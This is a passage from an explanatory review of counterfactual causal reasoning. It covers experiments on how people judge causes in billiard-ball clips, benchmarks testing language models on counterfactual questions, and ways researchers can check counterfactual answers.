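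Lange and Kording would judge a causal model by whether it is good enough to act on. By that standard, a shallow understanding of how a toilet works is harmless until the toilet breaks, but it would be a serious fault in a plumber or in an AI system that gives plumbing advice.

A fairer test of explaining away would state what the existing questions leave open. One version could say that only burned toast or a low battery ever sets off the alarm. Another could say that these two causes often fail to set it off and that steam sets it off on half of all mornings. With the probabilities used earlier, the drop should be 0.70 in the first version and 0.06 in the second. A person or model that gave the same answers to both versions would be explaining away by habit, whether strongly or weakly.

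## Counterfactual thinking in people and in models

The smoke alarm questions are about how likely a cause is. A counterfactual question, which belongs to the top level of the causal hierarchy, is whether the alarm would have stayed silent this morning if nobody had burned the toast. It would have if the battery was fine, but a low battery would have set it off anyway. Researchers disagree about whether generative models can work out the answers to such questions or only produce answers that sound right.

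Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, lists three things people need to think counterfactually: a mental model of the world that can generate events, the ability to change something in that model, and the ability to simulate what follows.

### Imagining a collision without one of the balls

Philosophers disagree about what makes one event the cause of another. Process theories hold that a cause passes something, such as force, to its effect, while counterfactual theories hold that the effect would not have happened without the cause. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) used clips of billiard balls to find out how people judge causes.

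In a typical clip, ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. According to the counterfactual simulation model, people decide whether A caused this by imagining the scene without A. They can't be sure where B would have gone, so the model runs many simulations and slightly changes B's direction at random from the moment when the balls would have collided. The simplest version is

strength of causal judgment = P(B would have missed, given what happened and with A removed)

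If B misses the gate in 80 of 100 simulations, the probability is 0.8, and the model predicts that people will mostly agree that A caused B to go in. If B misses in only 5, the model predicts that they will mostly disagree, even though A hit B just as hard.

In one experiment, 82 people judged pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically. In one clip, a brick would have blocked B if A had not changed its course. In the other, the brick stood elsewhere, and B would have gone through the gate anyway. People gave A much more credit in the first clip. Other pairs used a teleport that would have carried B to the gate if it was switched on. People had no trouble with these either, though nobody has everyday experience of teleports. A theory that considers only how the balls moved can't explain why people judged the paired clips differently.

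People also estimated where B would have gone without A. Across clips, the average estimates correlated with the average causal judgments at 0.99 among people who made the estimates first and at 0.92 among people who judged causes first. The 0.92 figure is the better guide to what people do unprompted, because the group that estimated first had already practiced imagining A's absence and had seen the correct answers. People who judged causes first also gave A somewhat more credit in some clips where B would have gone in anyway, so how the event happened seems to matter too.

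The simple test fails when two balls hit a resting ball at the same moment and either would have knocked it in. Removing one of them doesn't change whether the target ball goes in, yet both seem to be causes. The full model therefore adds other tests. One is whether moving a ball slightly would have changed when or where the target went in. Another is whether the ball would have made the difference alone, with every other possible cause removed. The table gives the model's results for two kinds of clip.

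| Ball | Target would have missed without it | Moving it changes how the target goes in | Enough without the other ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ball in a chain | 1.00 | Yes | 0.67 |
| Middle ball in a chain | 0.34 | Yes | 0 |
| One of two balls that hit together | 0.01 | Yes | 0.99 |

People's judgments reflected several of these tests, and the model fitted those judgments better than a rule based only on what actually happened. However, the researchers estimated each test's weight from the same judgments, so the model doesn't explain why people weigh the tests as they do.

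### Eye movements

Matching judgments don't prove that people run simulations. To get more direct evidence, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (*Eye-tracking causality*, 2017) recorded where 30 people looked while watching similar clips. Ten judged whether A caused or prevented the outcome, ten judged where B would have gone without A, and ten judged only how close B came to the middle of the gate. The first group's instructions did not mention what would have happened without A.

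Before the collision, 23% of the first group's eye movements landed along the path that B would have taken without A, compared with 22% for the second group and 6% for the third. People judging causes looked along this path more often when it was hard to tell whether B would have gone in. The model also predicted causal judgments better for people who looked along the path more, although this result comes from only ten people.

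This analysis covers only eye movements made before the balls collided, because afterwards A often rolled along the same path. But since there was not yet a collision to imagine away, the looks might show a prediction about B rather than a counterfactual. The researchers reply that people were gathering information they would need to answer the causal question.

### Using what actually happened

A prediction and a counterfactual judgment about the same event can differ. *What would have happened?* describes clips in which a block in front of the gate sometimes moves. If the block moves away half the time, then before it moves, the chance that B would go in without A is at most 50%. Someone who has seen the block move away can say that B would have gone in without A. The paper concludes that causal judgments depend on counterfactuals like this one, and that predictions alone are not enough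 to explain those judgments.

Watching the block supplies the first step of a counterfactual, abduction, which means inferring the circumstances of the particular case. World models can easily leave this step out. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) contrasts two ways to predict with a video model what would have happened if a car had braked. In direct prediction, the model receives the footage up to that moment and the new action. A counterfactual also uses the footage of what followed. If that footage shows a cyclist turning left for reasons unrelated to the car, the cyclist should turn left in the counterfactual too. A model that receives only the earlier footage might predict that the cyclist goes straight, which would be a reasonable forecast but the wrong counterfactual.

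*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a simulation without abduction "conditional generation with causal language attached". By this standard, most "what if" prompts for video generators test interventions at best.

### People simulate simplified stories

The billiard model gives every object an exact size, position and speed. In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) doubt that people's mental models are this detailed. They cite evidence that people simulate only part of a scene and often imagine simultaneous events one at a time.

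Their own experiments show that people discard details they don't need. In one, people learned over 16 rounds which objects set off a blicket machine. For some people only shape mattered, and for others only color. The researchers then unexpectedly asked which of four objects had just been on the machine. About 45% chose correctly, and about 30% chose the object that matched it only on the feature that mattered. People who had seen just two rounds remembered the object better, because they had not yet learned what to ignore.

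In another experiment, people learned whether a cube placed on a ramp would end up beyond a finish line. When asked for its exact final position, they often confused two positions on the same side of the line. They could therefore have said whether a different cube would have crossed the line, but could not have reliably said where it would have stopped.

A third experiment showed people only the start and end of each event. Some saw cubes end up at the foot of the slope. Others saw them end up behind the ramp's high side, which ordinary sliding can't explain. The researchers then turned the ramp around. In the first group, 95 of 120 people consistently expected the cubes to follow the slope. In the second, 45 of 119 answered as if the ramp pushed cubes uphill, and 27 as if something invisible pushed them toward the finish line. Both explanations fit everything the second group had seen,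 but they predict different places where the cubes would have gone if the ramp had faced the other way.

This is the problem of Pearl's hierarchy on a small scale. People filled the gap with a story that nothing they had seen showed to be right. The evidence that they used stories comes mainly from the second group. Over all the answers, a model without causal stories fitted almost as well (a correlation of 0.96 against 0.97), but it wrongly predicted that turning the ramp around would mirror people's answers. Shin and colleagues wrote the three possible stories themselves, so their model doesn't explain how people come up with them.

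### Early tests of language models

CLadder, a 2023 test by Jin and colleagues, helped shape the debate about language models. It describes a small causal system in words and asks a yes/no question about it. A program computes the correct answer from the causal graph, and the questions cover all three levels of the hierarchy (*RE-IMAGINE*, 2025). Some questions contradict common knowledge and others use made-up variables, so remembering facts is little help. GPT-4 answered 70.4% of all questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning, but only 62.05% of the counterfactual ones, according to *CRAwDAD* (2025).

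Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues instead changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where each column carries at nine. Models did much worse under the changed rules, which suggested that they relied partly on procedures specific to the usual version. These tasks test whether a model can set aside what is normally true, which every counterfactual requires, but they don't test abduction because they involve no particular past event.

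### Do reasoning models compute the answer?

Scores on CLadder soon rose. *CRAwDAD* reports that DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3-mini, which all reason at length before answering, scored between 89% and 92.2% on a sample of 100 questions. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because CLadder's questions vary greatly in difficulty and a small sample may contain a larger share of easy ones.

High scores may not mean that a model has learned causal reasoning. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) shows that a program can do well on CLadder without causal reasoning. The paper also tested several leading models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. They scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance and 29 to 44 points below their CLadder scores. A simple classifier that used only superficial features of the wording scored 79.1%.

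The classifier's score is a reason to distrust CounterBench too, since the benchmark's wording evidently gives away many answers. The language models did not use those clues, and their low scores are evidence against a general skill at formal counterfactuals. But the scores don't show which step failed. Models that can figure out how an unfamiliar machine works by experimenting might also have interpreted the questions differently from the people who wrote them.

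*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out another weakness of existing tests. Many skip abduction and so overestimate what models can do. The paper instead uses programs and math problems that require all three steps. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, then returns the sum if it is 10 or less and the word "high" otherwise. Given the input 3, it returned 7. To say what it would have returned for the input 8, a model must infer that the hidden number was 4, change the input to 8 and recompute. The sum is 12, so the answer is "high". If the question stated the hidden number, the model could skip abduction.

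Such problems also show when the observed result doesn't determine the counterfactual answer. If the input was 8 and the program returned "high", the hidden number was at least 3. For the input 3, the program might have returned 6, 7 or any higher result, so a model's answer is unjustified if it gives only one number.

A model can't have memorized the answer to a newly generated program, so if it isn't computing the answer, it is most likely using a shortcut based on the form of the question. Training on programs with one kind of structure and testing on another makes shortcuts less useful. *Executable Counterfactuals* does this, and presents reinforcement learning as a promising way to improve models. But a correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it. The best evidence of real computation still comes from the small transformer of Butkus and Kriegeskorte, whose counterfactual answers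 changed when they edited its internal causal model. For large reasoning models, test scores support the narrower conclusion that they can often carry out a counterfactual calculation when the problem states the mechanism clearly, but can't do so reliably when problems are worded differently.

### Questions without a single right answer

People usually ask counterfactual questions about history, technology or their own lives, where nobody has written down the mechanism. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Several answers could be reasonable, so the benchmark grades the explanation rather than the conclusion.

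GPT-5.4 grades each answer in two ways. It breaks the answer into a chain of causes and effects and checks whether the text supports each link. It also scores the answer against a list of requirements, such as sticking to the imagined change and covering the main mechanisms. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62% overall, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11%. On the causal-link check, GPT-5.5 scored 72.77% for science and technology but only 57.38% for history and society.

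The benchmark can detect an answer that contradicts itself, leaves out a step or drifts back to the real world, for example by mentioning a mobile app in a history without smartphones. Its scores are not the share of counterfactuals that the models got right. The check of causal links measures whether an answer clearly states each connection, and Wang and colleagues caution that it does not fully judge real-world correctness. An answer could therefore score well on this check by giving a clear and detailed account of something that would never have happened. The grader also comes from the same company as the winning model and may favor its style.

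### Rerunning a text with the same noise

Researchers can calculate exactly what a language model would have written if its prompt had been different. A random number selects each token from the possible next tokens, so text generation is a structural causal model in which each token is a function of the earlier text and some noise. Anyone who saves the random numbers can change the prompt and run the model again with the same noise, as *Twin Rollouts* proposes for video.

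Suppose that after "In July she packed a", a model gives "swimsuit" a probability of 0.7 and "coat" 0.3. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "swimsuit" if the number is below 0.7 and "coat" otherwise. It draws 0.5, so it writes "swimsuit". If "July" is changed to "January", the probability of "swimsuit" falls to 0.2, and the same draw of 0.5 gives "coat". If the draw had been 0.1, the word would have been "swimsuit" in both months.

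Even here, the probabilities don't determine the answer. Of the draws that give "swimsuit" in July, two in seven also give it in January. Suppose a second program uses the same rule for July but writes "swimsuit" in January only if the draw is above 0.8. The probabilities for each month stay the same, but no draw gives "swimsuit" in both. The two programs give different answers to the counterfactual, but no test of their output could distinguish them, just as a trial could not distinguish the two accounts of the pill. Here, though, an engineer can read the program to find out which rule it uses.

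The result shows what the model would have written. It doesn't show that the woman would have packed a coat, because she exists only in text generated from patterns the model learned. If the model wrongly associated January with cold weather in Australia, the rerun would reproduce that mistake.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) keeps these two questions apart. It considers a language model that turns a user's request into actions on an outside system, then reports the results. To find out what actions the language model would have taken if the user had asked for something else, the method reruns it on the other request with its original noise. This step can be exact. Working out what those actions would have achieved requires a separate model of the outside system and an estimate of the conditions at the time, so the result is only as good as that model.

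### How anyone could check a counterfactual

Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a fluent answer to a counterfactual question is easy to give and hard to refute. With a simulator, researchers can check the answer for the simulated world. The researchers who made the billiard clips could delete ball A, run the physics program again and show people where B would have gone. CausalCascade checked video generators in the same way, and rerunning a program with a new input settles a counterfactual question about code. In each case, the checker knows the mechanism and can change one thing while holding everything else fixed.

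Repeating a real event comes close to showing the counterfactual outcome when little varies between attempts. For example, someone could roll a real ball B from the same spot without ball A. The difference between the two takes of a Physics-IQ experiment shows roughly how far to trust a repetition. Repetition doesn't work for a patient or a war, because the first outcome changes the conditions for a second attempt.

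Experiments on groups can still rule out some answers about individuals. Suppose a trial finds that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it. Out of every 100 patients, 70 would recover if treated and 40 if untreated, so at least 10 and at most 40 would recover either way. Among treated patients who recovered, the share who would have recovered anyway is therefore between 14% and 57%. This rules out a model's estimate of 80%, even though no one has observed any of these counterfactuals. An estimate within the range, such as 30%, might be right, but supporting it would require evidence about how the drug works.

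Simulators don't have this uncertainty only because their designers chose the mechanism. The billiard clips had no friction, and the balls lost no energy when they collided. A model that correctly predicts where ball B would have gone in the clip could still be wrong about a real table, where the ball might have stopped before it reached the gate.
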